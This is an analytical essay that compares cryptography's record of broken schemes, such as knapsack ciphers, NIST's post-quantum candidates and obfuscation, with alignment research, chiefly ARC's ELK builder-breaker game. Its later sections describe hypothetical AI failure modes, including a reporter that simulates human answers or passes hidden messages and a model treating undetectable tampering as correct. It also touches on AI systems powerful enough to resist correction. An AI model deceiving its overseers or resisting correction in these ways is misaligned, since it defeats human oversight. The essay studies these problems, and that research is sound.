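With public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message using a published key, but only someone with the matching secret key can read it. In 1978, Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman proposed a scheme that uses the knapsack problem: given a list of numbers and a total, find which of the numbers add up to it. Odlyzko, in *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems*, gives the full recipe. With unrealistically small numbers, it works like this:

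1. The receiver chooses secret numbers, each larger than the sum of those before it, such as 2, 3, 7 and 14.
2. She multiplies each by 12, divides by 31 and keeps the remainder. This gives 24, 5, 22 and 13, which she publishes.
3. To send her the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, somebody adds the first, third and fourth public numbers and sends the total, 59.
4. She multiplies 59 by 13, which undoes the multiplication by 12, and takes the remainder after dividing by 31. The result is 23, and the only way to make 23 from her secret numbers is 14 + 7 + 2.

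An eavesdropper sees only the public numbers and the total. With 100 numbers on the list, the fastest known method for the general problem takes roughly 2⁵⁰ steps. The scheme could also run more than 100 times faster than RSA, its main rival.

The knapsack problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast way to solve every case would give a fast way to solve every problem in NP. This protects the scheme less than it seems to, because NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, while the scheme uses lists with a hidden structure. Gilles Brassard had also proved that breaking a scheme like this can't be as hard as an NP-complete problem unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

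Adi Shamir announced an attack in the spring of 1982. Let *M* be the secret divisor and *U* the number that undoes the secret multiplication (31 and 13 in the example). For each public number *a* and its secret counterpart *b*, there is a whole number *k* such that *aU* − *kM* = *b*. Dividing by *aM* gives:

*U*/*M* − *k*/*a* = *b*/(*aM*)

The right-hand side is tiny, so all the fractions *k*/*a* lie close to *U*/*M*. In the example, *U*/*M* is about 0.419 and the fractions are about 0.417, 0.400, 0.409 and 0.385. With 100 numbers of the recommended size, the fractions for the smallest secret numbers agree to within about 2⁻³⁰⁰. Such close agreement almost never happens by accident, so an attacker can use it to find the values of *k* and then estimate *U*/*M*. The attacker doesn't need the receiver's secrets, because any *U* and *M* that turn the public list back into an easy one will decrypt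 the messages.

Designers tried disguising the list with several multiplications in a row, and Ernest Brickell broke that version in 1984, winning $1,000 from Merkle. Brickell, and separately Odlyzko and Jeffrey Lagarias, also found attacks that work however the designer made the list. What matters is its density:

density = how many numbers are on the list / size of the largest number in bits

A Merkle–Hellman list of 100 numbers, each about 200 bits long, has a density of about 100/200, or 0.5. The early attacks worked, at least in theory, on almost all lists with a density below 0.6463. In a post to the Cypherpunks mailing list, bal (1993) reported that he and his colleagues had raised the limit to about 0.9408. Above a density of 1, two messages can have the same total, so the receiver may not know which one was sent. These results count against nearly the whole family, because a designer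 needs a density high enough to resist the attacks but low enough to avoid ambiguous totals. A scheme by Benny Chor and Ronald Rivest lasted longer than most, until Serge Vaudenay broke its proposed versions in 1998.

The attacks broke most knapsack schemes but also produced a useful technique. An attacker turns the public list into a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, in which the message corresponds to an unusually short step between two points. László Lovász had recently helped develop an algorithm for finding short steps. Later researchers improved it and learned which lattices resist it, and cryptographers now use its descendants to estimate the strength of lattice-based encryption. The attacks contributed much less to the success of RSA, which people trusted because nobody found a fast way to factor large numbers.

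### A public competition

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA. In 2016, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for schemes that would resist such an attack. It later opened a second competition for more digital signature schemes, which show who wrote a message and that nobody has changed it.

| Stage | First competition | Additional signatures |
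|---|---|---|
| Submissions accepted | 69 (December 2017) | 40 (July 2023) |
| Second round | 26 (January 2019) | 14 (October 2024) |
| Third round | 15 (July 2020) | 9 (May 2026) |
| Chosen | 4 (July 2022) | None yet |

Attackers broke some of the schemes that dropped out, and NIST passed over others because they were slower, larger or less well understood.

Two breaks in 2022 came very late in NIST's selection process. Rainbow was one of three signature finalists when Ward Beullens showed that he could recover a secret key for one of its published versions in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. Rainbow's designers had added extra layers to an older scheme, Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar, to make it more efficient, and Beullens exploited those layers. The older scheme survived, and in May 2026 NIST advanced it as one of nine signature schemes. Three of the others are its relatives, and Beullens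 helped design one of them.

SIKE was an encryption scheme that NIST had kept for further study in July 2022. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven found an attack that broke it in less than an hour on a single ordinary computer. According to Interesting Engineering's *Decades-old math theorem cracks US government encryption algorithm*, they used a 1997 theorem that Ernst Kani had not written for cryptography. SIKE kept a path between two elliptic curves secret but published extra points that its users needed, and the attack relied on those points. SQIsign, a signature scheme from the same branch of mathematics, doesn't publish such points, and its designers later used Kani's theorem to make it faster.

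NIST published its first three standards in August 2024. ML-KEM, for agreeing on encryption keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, both depend on lattices. FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks* describes the third, SLH-DSA, as a second line of defence that uses different mathematics. In 2025, NIST chose HQC as a backup for ML-KEM. According to Cloudflare's *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms*, most of the traffic the internet company handled was using ML-KEM by mid-2026.

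The signature competition lost a candidate, HAWK, in July 2026. HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview improved the best known attack on it in 60 hours. Anthropic described this as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. If that means going from 128 bits to 64, an attack takes 2⁶⁴ times fewer steps. HAWK's designers withdrew it about 17 hours after the announcement, though Qtonic Quantum notes that the designers had seen the attack in June. None of the eight remaining candidates relies on lattices.

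### Program obfuscation

People could still use RSA when Shamir broke the knapsack scheme, and NIST had other signature schemes to choose from when Rainbow was broken. Program obfuscation is a closer match for alignment because for years every candidate had failed or looked likely to fail.

Obfuscation is the kind of scrambling that ARC's breaker used to disguise a human simulator. In 2001, Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no method can scramble every program perfectly. They suggested a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell which one a scrambled program came from.

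Sanjam Garg, Amit Sahai and four colleagues proposed the first candidate indistinguishability obfuscator in 2013. It needed a multilinear map, a new tool for adding and multiplying hidden numbers a limited number of times and then checking whether the result is zero. The check was supposed to reveal only yes or no, but attackers found that it leaked much more. In 2015, Jung Hee Cheon and colleagues used such leaks to recover all the secrets of one kind of map. In 2016, Eric Miles, Sahai and Mark Zhandry used related leaks to attack several obfuscators directly. Designers patched their schemes, and attackers broke some of the patches.

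Other researchers tried to reduce what an obfuscator needed from the map. Huijia Lin showed in 2016 that a fixed number of multiplications in a row was enough, however large the program, and she and others soon reduced the number to three under extra assumptions. Reducing it to two would let them use bilinear maps, which cryptographers had been using and attacking since about 2000. One early route to two failed because it needed a kind of random number generator that turned out not to exist. In 2020, Aayush Jain, Lin and Sahai found another route and proved their obfuscator secure under four assumptions, all of which researchers had already studied for other purposes.

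Their obfuscator is far too slow to use, and a quantum computer would break it. Still, it settled whether people could expect obfuscation to be possible. The attacks helped by showing that the new maps were untrustworthy, which gave researchers a reason to keep reducing what they needed until an old tool could provide it. An alignment researcher taking the same route would need an older tool that people already trust, and there is no obvious candidate.

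### Agreeing on what counts as a break

All the obfuscation researchers worked towards the same definition, so everyone could tell whether a candidate had failed. Cryptography didn't start out with such definitions. In his 2021 post on methodology, Christiano compared his failure stories to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how somebody might learn a secret and only gradually turned them into definitions.

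Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published the most important of these definitions in 1982. One way to state it is as a game. An attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them picked at random, and guesses which it is. The attacker's score is:

advantage = |chance of guessing correctly − 1/2|

A scheme is secure if no efficient attacker has more than a negligible advantage.

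Under a definition like this, a leak can count as a break even if nobody knows how to exploit it. In the knapsack example, 5 and 13 are the only odd numbers on the public list, so an odd total means that the sender included exactly one of them. Odlyzko recalls that experts found this leak suspicious, although nobody ever found a way to exploit it. Under the 1982 definition, the leak is enough to break the scheme, because an attacker could choose one message with an odd total and one with an even total, and always tell which one was encrypted.

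Unlike cryptography, alignment has few formal definitions of what counts as a break. The conditions for a corrigible agent come closest, and breakers have been able to calculate exactly which designs violate them. ELK still relies on people's judgement of what a model knows, and there is no formal test for the complaint that a plan misses the hard part. Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many of the defences for image classifiers, gives a simpler example in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He asks alignment researchers what mathematical function equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise, and says he doesn't know how to write one.

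Carlini has also called the study of attacks on machine learning "pre-Shannon", meaning it resembles cryptography before Claude Shannon gave it a mathematical theory in the 1940s. If he is right, alignment is at least as early in its development, and cryptography at the time of NIST's competition was too mature to be a good comparison.

### Attacks that are cheap and easy to check

Someone who breaks an encryption scheme can publish a secret key, and anyone can check that it works. This is why nobody spent years arguing about whether SIKE was broken. In alignment, a counterexample on paper is easy to produce but open to dispute, while one found by testing a system is decisive only for that system.

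Carlini's field shows that quick, decisive attacks aren't enough to produce trusted schemes. People have to look for bugs in ordinary software one by one, but gradients let an attacker find an image classifier's mistakes automatically. Carlini says he can find out within two days whether a defence works. One defence from a leading security conference became more accurate when its inventors attacked it, which should have made them suspicious. Carlini changed one character of code to reverse the direction of the attack's search, and accuracy fell to 5%. Yet he says that after ten years and more than nine thousand papers, the field has made very limited progress, and that the best results levelled off after 2020.

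He suspects that the problem may be too hard as stated, since the attacker knows the whole model and can change any pixel. He expects alignment to be harder still, because researchers can't state the goal precisely and can't search through text as smoothly as through pixels. When somebody asked whether text might be easier to defend because it offers far fewer possible inputs, he agreed that it might, but he worried that nobody would know whether a defence had worked. He advises alignment researchers to choose a problem that doesn't require them to solve adversarial examples first.

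Carlini argues that if a determined attacker can't make a model misbehave, the model won't misbehave by chance. But a model that misbehaves when somebody searches for the right input might never do so otherwise, so his field's record is more discouraging for stopping misuse than for preventing a model from developing bad goals of its own.

Cryptographers can also make attacks much harder by lengthening the key, and neither of the other fields has found an equivalent. If the best attack on a scheme takes 2ⁿ steps for a key of *n* bits, adding ten bits multiplies the attacker's work by 1,024 and barely slows the user. Developers know of no setting that makes a classifier a thousand times harder to fool with only a small drawback. In ARC's game, size helps the breaker, who can defeat several penalties just by making the predictor bigger.

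### Public targets and credit for breakers

NIST's candidates come with full specifications, code and parameters, and NIST asks people to attack them. Liu (2025), in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, encouraged readers to break the schemes and look for mistakes in their security proofs. SIKE carried a $50,000 prize for a successful attack. Breaking schemes also helps people's careers as designers. Sahai, for example, helped propose the first obfuscator, break its successors and build the one that lasted.

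Alignment methods face less outside attack than cryptographic schemes do. ARC published its rules and the unfavourable world it assumes, but it gave most of its prize money to builders and did most of the breaking itself. Outsiders can attack the models that AI companies release, but seldom the full training methods, which companies mostly keep private.

Failed attacks matter too, because cryptographers come to trust a scheme when people have tried to break it and couldn't. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that AI companies will need to share what they tried, what resisted and how much effort each attempt took. Alignment researchers rarely publish such records, so when nobody has refuted a method, it can be hard to tell whether anybody tried. This gap would be among the easier ones to fix, since publishing the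 records needs no new theory.

### Tying many schemes to one problem

A reduction is a proof that anyone who can break a scheme can also solve some mathematical problem. If many schemes reduce to the same problem, attackers can concentrate on it, and each failed attempt to solve it is evidence that all the schemes are secure. The knapsack schemes had no such proof. Their designers started from a hard problem but used special cases of it that were easy to solve.

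Reductions can also guarantee less than people assume. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) criticises the documentation for Kyber, which became ML-KEM, because it opens by tying Kyber's security to a lattice problem but mentions only on page 19 that the reduction is "non-tight". In an invented example, suppose that the problem takes 2¹⁴⁰ steps to solve, and that the proof converts any attack on the scheme into a solution that takes 2⁴⁰ times as long as the attack. The proof then guarantees only that attacks take at least 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Someone who read only the first page would miss this kind of gap.

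ARC's assumption that honest translation can be much harder than simulating a human plays a role similar to a hardness assumption in cryptography, but it is used to refute proposals. Disproving it would bring rejected proposals back into consideration, while disproving a cryptographic assumption breaks the schemes that depend on it. The theorems about debate are more like cryptographic reductions because they guarantee good behaviour if certain conditions hold, but nobody has spent decades attacking those conditions. The 2025 post *A perspective on AI safety* concludes more generally that even sophisticated defences are hard to trust without a clear account of why they should work.

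### How far cryptographers trust the survivors

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, written with the help of unreleased Claude models. One describes a quantum algorithm that would solve some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA faster than earlier methods, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), the company said that this result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the more regular kind that both standards use. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices.

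A review group of 21 independent cryptographers found that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard, as MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports. They called the resources it needs "galactic", according to Free Press Journal, but expected people to improve the attack soon. They recommended combining schemes that use different mathematics, and asked NIST to standardise a wider variety. NIST reviewed the research and reaffirmed its confidence in the standards.

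An attack can reduce trust in a cryptographic scheme without destroying that trust, because cryptographers can estimate how much computation the attack needs at real key sizes. Nobody can say how close ARC's human simulator is to occurring in a real network, so its main effect is to divide people who accept the worst-case standard from people who don't.

The lattice result also resembles alignment research in that it concerns machines nobody has built. Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits, pointed out that this makes such findings hard to verify. Cryptographers can still verify them because physicists have given them an exact model of what a quantum computer can do. Alignment researchers have no comparable model of a future AI, and ARC's game uses Bayes nets as a stand-in.

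The advice to combine schemes and replace broken ones quickly also applies poorly to alignment. When a cryptographic scheme fails, people can usually switch to another, although attackers may be able to read messages they stored earlier. If an alignment method failed in a system powerful enough to resist correction, developers might not be able to switch.

### Should this history make people pessimistic?

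A commenter on Christiano's methodology post said the analogy with cryptography made them much more pessimistic about alignment, and asked why it didn't do the same for Christiano. The commenter also asked whether he would want something like security proofs before letting an AI become superintelligent.

Christiano said he was unsure, and that he might become more pessimistic if he went through concrete cases in which people's analyses had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways. In his experience, though, theorists can easily describe possible attacks on practical systems, and the attacks succeed because people don't care enough about security to prevent them. He expected he could take almost any deployed system with a security proof and quickly describe an attack the proof didn't cover. On this view, the failures are well within what a paranoid theorist would have worried about.

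He would want proofs of the properties that can be proved, along with attempts to make the method fail and experiments in which developers make the training as unfavourable as possible.

SIKE is a partial test of Christiano's view. Its attackers showed that the mathematical assumption inside its security model was false, rather than going around the model. One of SIKE's designers was surprised at the kind of mathematics that broke it. This is the sort of subtle failure that Christiano said might change his mind. But Christophe Petit had shown in 2017 that the extra published points were enough to break some modified versions of the scheme, so theorists had found the weak spot five years before the attack, though they didn't know how weak it was.

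Christiano also doubted the analogy because alignment seemed to him to be more about not creating an adversary in the first place. On a page quoted in *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset*, MIRI argues that designing a smarter-than-human AI so that it doesn't become adversarial puts a similar strain on designers as defending against an intelligent attacker.

Both can be right about different methods because, as Shlegeris pointed out, facing an optimiser differs from facing an undirected process. A method that relies on a checker to catch a powerful AI's bad plans faces an optimiser, as a cryptographer does. A method that shapes what an AI wants during training doesn't, unless the training has already produced something that works against it.

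## Judging what has been learned when every listed method has failed

Cryptographers can call the knapsack schemes useful failures partly because other schemes later succeeded. Alignment researchers have no successful method yet, so anyone who counts their failed methods as progress needs another reason. The usual one is that each failure narrows the search. That idea has a long history in science, but people developed it to choose between explanations, not between designs such as alignment methods.

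### Reasoning by elimination

In 1620, Francis Bacon set out a procedure for discovering the nature of things such as heat. He listed things that are hot, similar things that aren't, and things that are hot to varying degrees, and then rejected every explanation that conflicted with the lists. Moonlight is bright but doesn't feel warm, for example, so heat can't be the same thing as brightness. After many rejections, he concluded that heat is a kind of motion.

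The geologist Thomas Chamberlin argued in 1890 that researchers should work with several hypotheses at once, because someone with only one becomes attached to it and stops seeing its faults. He also noted that more than one hypothesis can be true. Rivers, glaciers and movements of the earth's crust may all have helped form the basins of the Great Lakes, so evidence for one doesn't eliminate the others.

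Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, turned elimination into a routine for every scientific problem:

1. Think of several hypotheses.
2. Design an experiment whose possible results would each exclude at least one of them.
3. Run it carefully enough to get a clear result.
4. Divide whatever remains into finer hypotheses, and start again.

Platt compared strong inference to climbing a tree, with the result of each experiment deciding which branch to take at the next fork. *Fifty years of J. R. Platt's strong inference* explains that the method appeals to new scientists partly because it makes great science a skill people can learn. Platt also believed that the method was responsible for the progress of the most successful sciences, but *The Weakness of Strong Inference* (2001) objects that he never showed that those sciences used it more often than others.

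In the early 1990s, the philosophers John Earman and James Hawthorne described elimination in terms of probability. Each hypothesis *h* starts with some probability, and evidence changes it by Bayes' rule:

new probability of *h* = old probability of *h* × P(evidence | *h*) / P(evidence)

Evidence against an explanation usually makes it less likely without ruling it out, and refutation is the extreme case. Suppose three explanations have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If the evidence is impossible under the first, the others rise to 60% and 40%. If it is only ten times less likely under the first than under the others, the three end up at about 9%, 55% and 36%.

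Earman's main example was gravity, where physicists had stopped testing rival theories one at a time and instead described a large class of them with a few numbers. One measurement could then exclude every theory that gave a number the wrong value. A breaker who looks for a counterexample to a whole family of methods is trying to do the same thing.

### The explanation nobody has thought of

Elimination supports the last remaining explanation only if the right one was on the list. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have often failed to list it. Nineteenth-century biologists, for instance, defended theories of heredity without having thought of the ones that later replaced them. Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably missing alternatives too. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, thinks that we learn more about science from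 this problem of unconceived alternatives than from the older, simpler argument that past theories turned out to be false, so ours probably will too.

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) offer a partial defence in *The No Alternatives Argument* by proving that a failed search for alternatives to a theory can be evidence for it. Before anyone had observed the Higgs boson, for example, particle physicists were confident that something like it existed, because they had looked hard for another way to account for the data and hadn't found one. If many alternatives existed, somebody would probably have found one, so finding none suggests there are few. The fewer there are, the more likely it is that scientists have already hit on the right theory. The proof works even for someone who suspects there are infinitely many alternatives, as long as they aren't certain of it.

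But the search may also have failed because the problem is too hard for the people working on it. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance that few alternatives exist and, independently, a 50% chance that the problem is hard. The table gives the chance that a long search finds nothing.

| | Problem is easy | Problem is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Few alternatives exist | 70% | 95% |
| Many alternatives exist | 10% | 90% |

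A search that finds nothing raises the probability that few alternatives exist from 50% to 62%, and the probability that the problem is hard from 50% to 70%. If the theory has a 60% chance of being right when there are few alternatives and a 20% chance when there are many, its overall chance rises only from 40% to 45%. In this example, the failure is stronger evidence of the researchers' limits than of the theory's truth. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen, and that scientists who start with different probabilities will disagree about how much the argument supports a theory.

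Others have questioned the proof's assumptions:

- It assumes that the number of alternatives doesn't depend on how complex the problem is. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, draws attention to this and proves a more general version of the theorem.
- van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s no alternatives argument*, says that the proof can't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept that a theory can gain support without empirical evidence.
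- Tushar Menon argues that the effect is significant only if one chooses implausible starting probabilities. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that the necessary probabilities are plausible in a successful research field.

Menon's objection is stronger in alignment, because the reply to it relies on a record of success that alignment research doesn't have. Alignment researchers also have no surviving theory for the argument to support. They have failed to find any method that works, which could mean that few or none exist, or that nobody is yet good enough at looking for them.

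### Why designs are different from explanations

If a list of rival explanations is complete, exactly one of them is true, so refuting all but one proves the last. Designs are different because several might work, or none might. Ruling out nine designs for a bridge doesn't show that the tenth will stand up, since the available materials might be too weak for any of them.

Suppose a researcher has four families of alignment methods and gives each a 15% chance of being the one kind that works. The researcher also gives a 25% chance that the kind that works is one nobody has listed, and a 15% chance that no method works. The second column of figures shows the chances after breakers refute all four families. The last column shows them if the counterexamples only reduce each family's chance from 15% to 5%, and the researcher then rescales the figures to add up to 100%.

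| | At the start | All four families refuted | Each keeps a third of its chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four listed families works | 60% | 0% | 33% |
| Something unlisted works | 25% | 62.5% | 42% |
| Nothing works | 15% | 37.5% | 25% |

In the middle column, eliminating the four families gives the researcher a good reason to look for new kinds of method, since only those still have a chance of success. It also raises the probability that no method exists from 15% to 37.5%. The researcher still considers an unlisted method five-thirds as likely as no method, because the four families would fail in either case.

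The rise to 62.5% also depends on the assumption that only one kind of method can work, and there is no obvious reason to believe this. If each family works or fails independently of the others, refuting four of them leaves the chance that an unlisted method works at 25% and raises the chance that nothing works from 39% to 75%. The researcher has learned to stop spending time on the four families, but has no more reason than before to expect a new idea to work.

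The last column matters because a counterexample under ARC's worst-case standard doesn't show that a method would usually fail. The discarded families may still account for a substantial share of the remaining chance that something will work in practice. In this example they account for a third of it, and a developer in a hurry might reasonably go back to them. A researcher who wants a method that works in every plausible case can leave them out.

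### Four accounts of scientific progress

Philosophers disagree about what makes science progress, and the main accounts give different verdicts on a list of failures.

According to Alexander Bird, a science progresses when it gains knowledge. Refuting a method can count as progress, since people can know that a method fails in a particular case. Dropping a method on a hunch doesn't count, even if the hunch was right, because a lucky guess isn't knowledge.

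Counterexamples on paper lie somewhere in between. Joe Carlsmith notes in his essay on automating alignment research that people have a fairly weak record of evaluating work they can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. Disagreements in fields such as philosophy and futurism last a long time.

Christiano and colleagues share part of this concern, because they think robust progress is very difficult without something similar to experiment or proof. But they think the research game provides enough feedback, because players must be able to make their ideas precise if asked. By this standard, they know that training on easy questions can fail, but have much weaker grounds for rejecting consistency checks.

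On Karl Popper's account, a science can progress by replacing one false theory with another that is closer to the truth. A design is neither true nor false, so this account can apply only to what researchers believe about the problem. ARC no longer believes the core difficulty is finding any training objective that favours the direct translator, but whether its new view is closer to the truth is hard to judge until somebody either finds a worst-case method or shows that there isn't one. In 1974, Pavel Tichý and David Miller separately proved that Popper's own definition of closeness to truth fails, because under it no false theory is ever closer to the truth than another.

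Larry Laudan judged research by the problems it solves, weighed against the ones it leaves open or creates. Alignment research looks worst by this standard, because its central problems remain open and each fix tends to raise new ones. At most, researchers have solved some smaller problems, such as how to favour an honest reporter when the predictor is small.

Finnur Dellsén's account is more favorable, because he thinks science progresses when people become better able to explain or predict things. Someone who has followed the ELK game can often predict how a new proposal will fail and explain why. ARC was able to sort about 90% of the contest entries by the counterexample that defeated them, which would have been impossible if each failure were an isolated accident. But this is an understanding of how proposals fare under ARC's rules, and it is good evidence about real networks only if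 they resemble the worlds ARC imagined.

### What ARC thinks it learned

Christiano and colleagues claim more than a list of dead ends. They say that their failed strategies revealed weaknesses in the counterexample itself:

- Penalties for slowness seem to give the direct translator a real advantage, although they don't solve the problem by themselves.
- The penalty on reporters that work with many predictors looks promising when the reporter is much simpler than the predictor, which they think is the typical case. They suggest combining it with consistency checks.
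- Looking at why a reporter gives consistent answers raises old philosophical questions about what counts as a reason, but it gives researchers two specific reporters to distinguish, which may make the questions easier.

A weakness here means a condition the breaker has to add. The human simulator originally needed only two different Bayes nets. To beat the later penalties, the breaker also had to assume that the predictor was enormous but simple to describe, and that inference with human concepts was easy enough. By the time of the contest, ARC's unfavourable world had nine features.

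Each feature added to the bad world makes it less likely, though it is hard to say by how much. If the nine features were independent and each had an even chance of holding, all nine would hold only 1 time in 512. But several of them follow from the idea that translating is harder than simulating, so they could easily all be true together. Under the worst-case standard, even an unlikely world is a valid counterexample.

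After the contest, a reader asked the Alignment Research Center (ARC) whether it now thought the problem was unsolvable or close to a solution. Mark Xu, one of the report's three authors, replied in the comments on ARC's results that after about nine months of work they had mostly ruled out a solution by "simple trick", but hadn't met anything like a core obstruction. He thought there was perhaps a one in three chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case. He expected to keep going until ARC found a fundamental reason why it was impossible, or had worked for a long time without tangible progress.

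Xu's answer shows that the failures had eliminated only the easiest possibility. The problem might still have a difficult solution or none at all. The original report had also forecast that, by the end of 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) would either be much closer to solving the problem or understand much better what made it difficult. ARC said that it was on track, but it then changed the question. It released a paper on formalising the presumption of independence, the habit of treating facts as unrelated until there is a reason not to, which it described as central to its approach to ELK at the time. ARC has since put most of its work on applying these ideas to ELK on hold, so the forecast now looks too optimistic.

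### What a participant learned

One entrant in the contest later reviewed the ELK report on the page where the Alignment Research Center had announced it. The reviewer benefited most from watching builder and breaker at work, and came to understand more deeply why alignment is difficult by having to explain why a particular training strategy might produce a human simulator.

The reviewer also described effects that had little to do with any particular proposal. In early 2022, junior researchers discussed training strategies over lunch and worked on ELK at weekend retreats. The reviewer persuaded a friend to move to Berkeley to work on the problem, and the friend later became a research resident at Anthropic. The reviewer guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with ELK, and quite plausibly more than 500.

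The same review raises doubts about the method. The reviewer found it strange to reject a proposal because of one counterexample, and would rather rank proposals by how much they reduce the chance of misalignment. For example, ARC might have estimated that some idea raised the chance of getting a direct translator by 2%. The reviewer also wanted to know what ARC would do if artificial general intelligence were two years away and the worst-case problem were still unsolved. Having so many people think about the same problem may also have reduced independent thinking in the field. That would have hurt the search for unlisted methods, which matter most once the listed ones have failed.

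### Whether anyone would have used the discarded methods

A sceptic could reply that nobody would have used the discarded proposals. No company was about to release a system whose safety depended on penalising reporters that work with too many predictors, so refuting that idea prevented no accidents. The researchers may have learned only about a game they invented.

The reply has some force against the more elaborate penalties, but not against training on easy questions. Christiano and colleagues observe that people optimistic about alignment often seem to assume that such training will work, even for very intelligent AI. Some of the techniques that Canavan and colleagues found unreliable in 2026 were real versions of it.

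Refutations can also save work. Many entrants in the contest thought of approaches that ARC had already considered, so people who hadn't read the objections would probably have reinvented those approaches and spent time finding their flaws. Christiano and colleagues say that knowing where ELK fails also shows people how far to trust debate, because debate runs into trouble when an AI knows things that its overseers can't learn. They also expect the failed strategies to be useful as partial remedies to choose from if experiments show that existing methods are breaking down.

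### Which refutations teach the most

Some counterexamples leave researchers much better informed than others, and three questions help to tell them apart.

*How many other methods does an objection rule out?* According to the essay *You won't solve alignment without agent foundations*, its objections rule out every proposal without explicit reasons to expect an aligned AI, which covers all the specific proposals its author knows of. These proposals have in common only that nobody has shown that they work, which doesn't help a designer choose a better one. A smaller class is more useful if its members share a feature that a designer can see and remove, such as a penalty that depends only on size.

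*Did the breaker need a new idea?* A counterexample that reuses an earlier one confirms that the earlier one was general, but otherwise teaches little. It isn't always obvious which kind a proposal needs. One contestant believed that ARC had no counterexample to a method that works backwards. It trains a model to predict the predictor's internal activity from a question and its answer. To answer a new question *Q*, developers try each possible answer *A* and pick the one that gives the highest value of:

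P(*A* | *Q*) × P(activity | *Q*, *A*)

Because all the answers in the training data are right, the contestant expected the model to go straight from "there is a diamond" to activity that represents a diamond, without working out when a person would say so.

A researcher who replied for ARC admitted misremembering the proposal, and after several exchanges agreed that it was more promising than proposals a reporter could defeat with hidden messages. The researcher then sketched a counterexample similar to the careful robber. The model treats people's answers as right until it generates an act of undetectable tampering, when it infers that the person was probably mistaken. The researcher said this wasn't yet a formal description. The contestant posted a rebuttal and later withdrew it. ARC had learned that the careful robber problem was more general than it first appeared, but ARC hadn't found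 a new kind of failure.

*Does it give later designs a requirement to meet?* A requirement is the most valuable result because it also applies to methods researchers haven't thought of yet, so it is still useful when every listed method has failed. The table applies all three questions to some earlier refutations.

| Refuted method | What fails with it | What the breaker added | Requirement for later designs |
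|---|---|---|---|
| Training a reporter on easy questions | Any method that judges reporters only by answers people can check | A bad reporter that fits the data perfectly | Use evidence beyond the answers, such as how the reporter calculates them |
| Penalising complex reporters | Any penalty on size alone | A predictor so large that translating it is more complex than simulating a person | Find a penalty that doesn't grow faster for the translator |
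| Utility indifference | Any agent that pursues its normal goal as if the button didn't exist | An agent that neglects its button without trying to change the chance of a press | Specify how much the agent should give up to keep the button working |
| Ensemble diversity in image classifiers | Possibly nothing else | Larger steps and more of them | None, though testers learned to attack for longer |

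A requirement is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. The requirement in the first row holds whenever people would answer at least one question outside the training set wrongly, which is almost certain. The requirement in the second row matters only if translation keeps getting harder as predictors grow, which nobody has established. Researchers who record each assumption beside its requirement will know which designs to reconsider if an experiment disproves the assumption.

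## Estimating how hard alignment is from the failed proposals

Researchers can know a requirement that a working method must meet without knowing how long it will take to find such a method. People need to estimate that time to decide how much to spend on alignment and how long to hold back more powerful AI. The failed proposals are evidence about it, and two simple models suggest how strong that evidence is.

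### Counting the attempts

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century what to expect from a series of attempts when you know nothing else about them. Suppose each attempt has the same unknown chance *p* of success, and that at the start you consider every value of *p* between 0 and 1 equally likely. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is:

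∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* / ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2)

The first integral is the chance of *n* failures followed by a success, and the second is the chance of *n* failures, both averaged over the possible values of *p*.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest that drew 197 entries, and none solved ELK. If each entry counts as a separate attempt, the next one has a 1/199 chance of succeeding, or about 0.5%. But ARC sorted most of the entries into nine main strategies, and counting each strategy as one attempt gives 1/11, or about 9%. ARC also described seven smaller ideas, and including them gives 1/18, or about 6%. So the same record supports estimates that differ by a factor of 18.

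The difference nearly disappears if we instead estimate the chance that repeating the whole effort would succeed. After *n* failures, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* attempts is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). Another 197 entries would have a 197/395 chance (about 50%) of including a solution, and another nine strategies would have a 9/19 chance (about 47%).

That estimate seems too optimistic because of its starting assumption. Treating every value of *p* as equally likely means giving even odds that most ideas for solving the problem will work, which is unreasonable for anyone who has looked at alignment. The assumption also rules out the possibility that no method exists.

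### Measuring effort instead

The second model comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Global Priorities Project, 2014). The paper covers problems such as building an economical fusion reactor or settling the Goldbach conjecture, where nobody knows the difficulty even to within a factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt assumes that solving a problem takes a fixed but unknown amount of effort, and that any smaller amount won't solve it.

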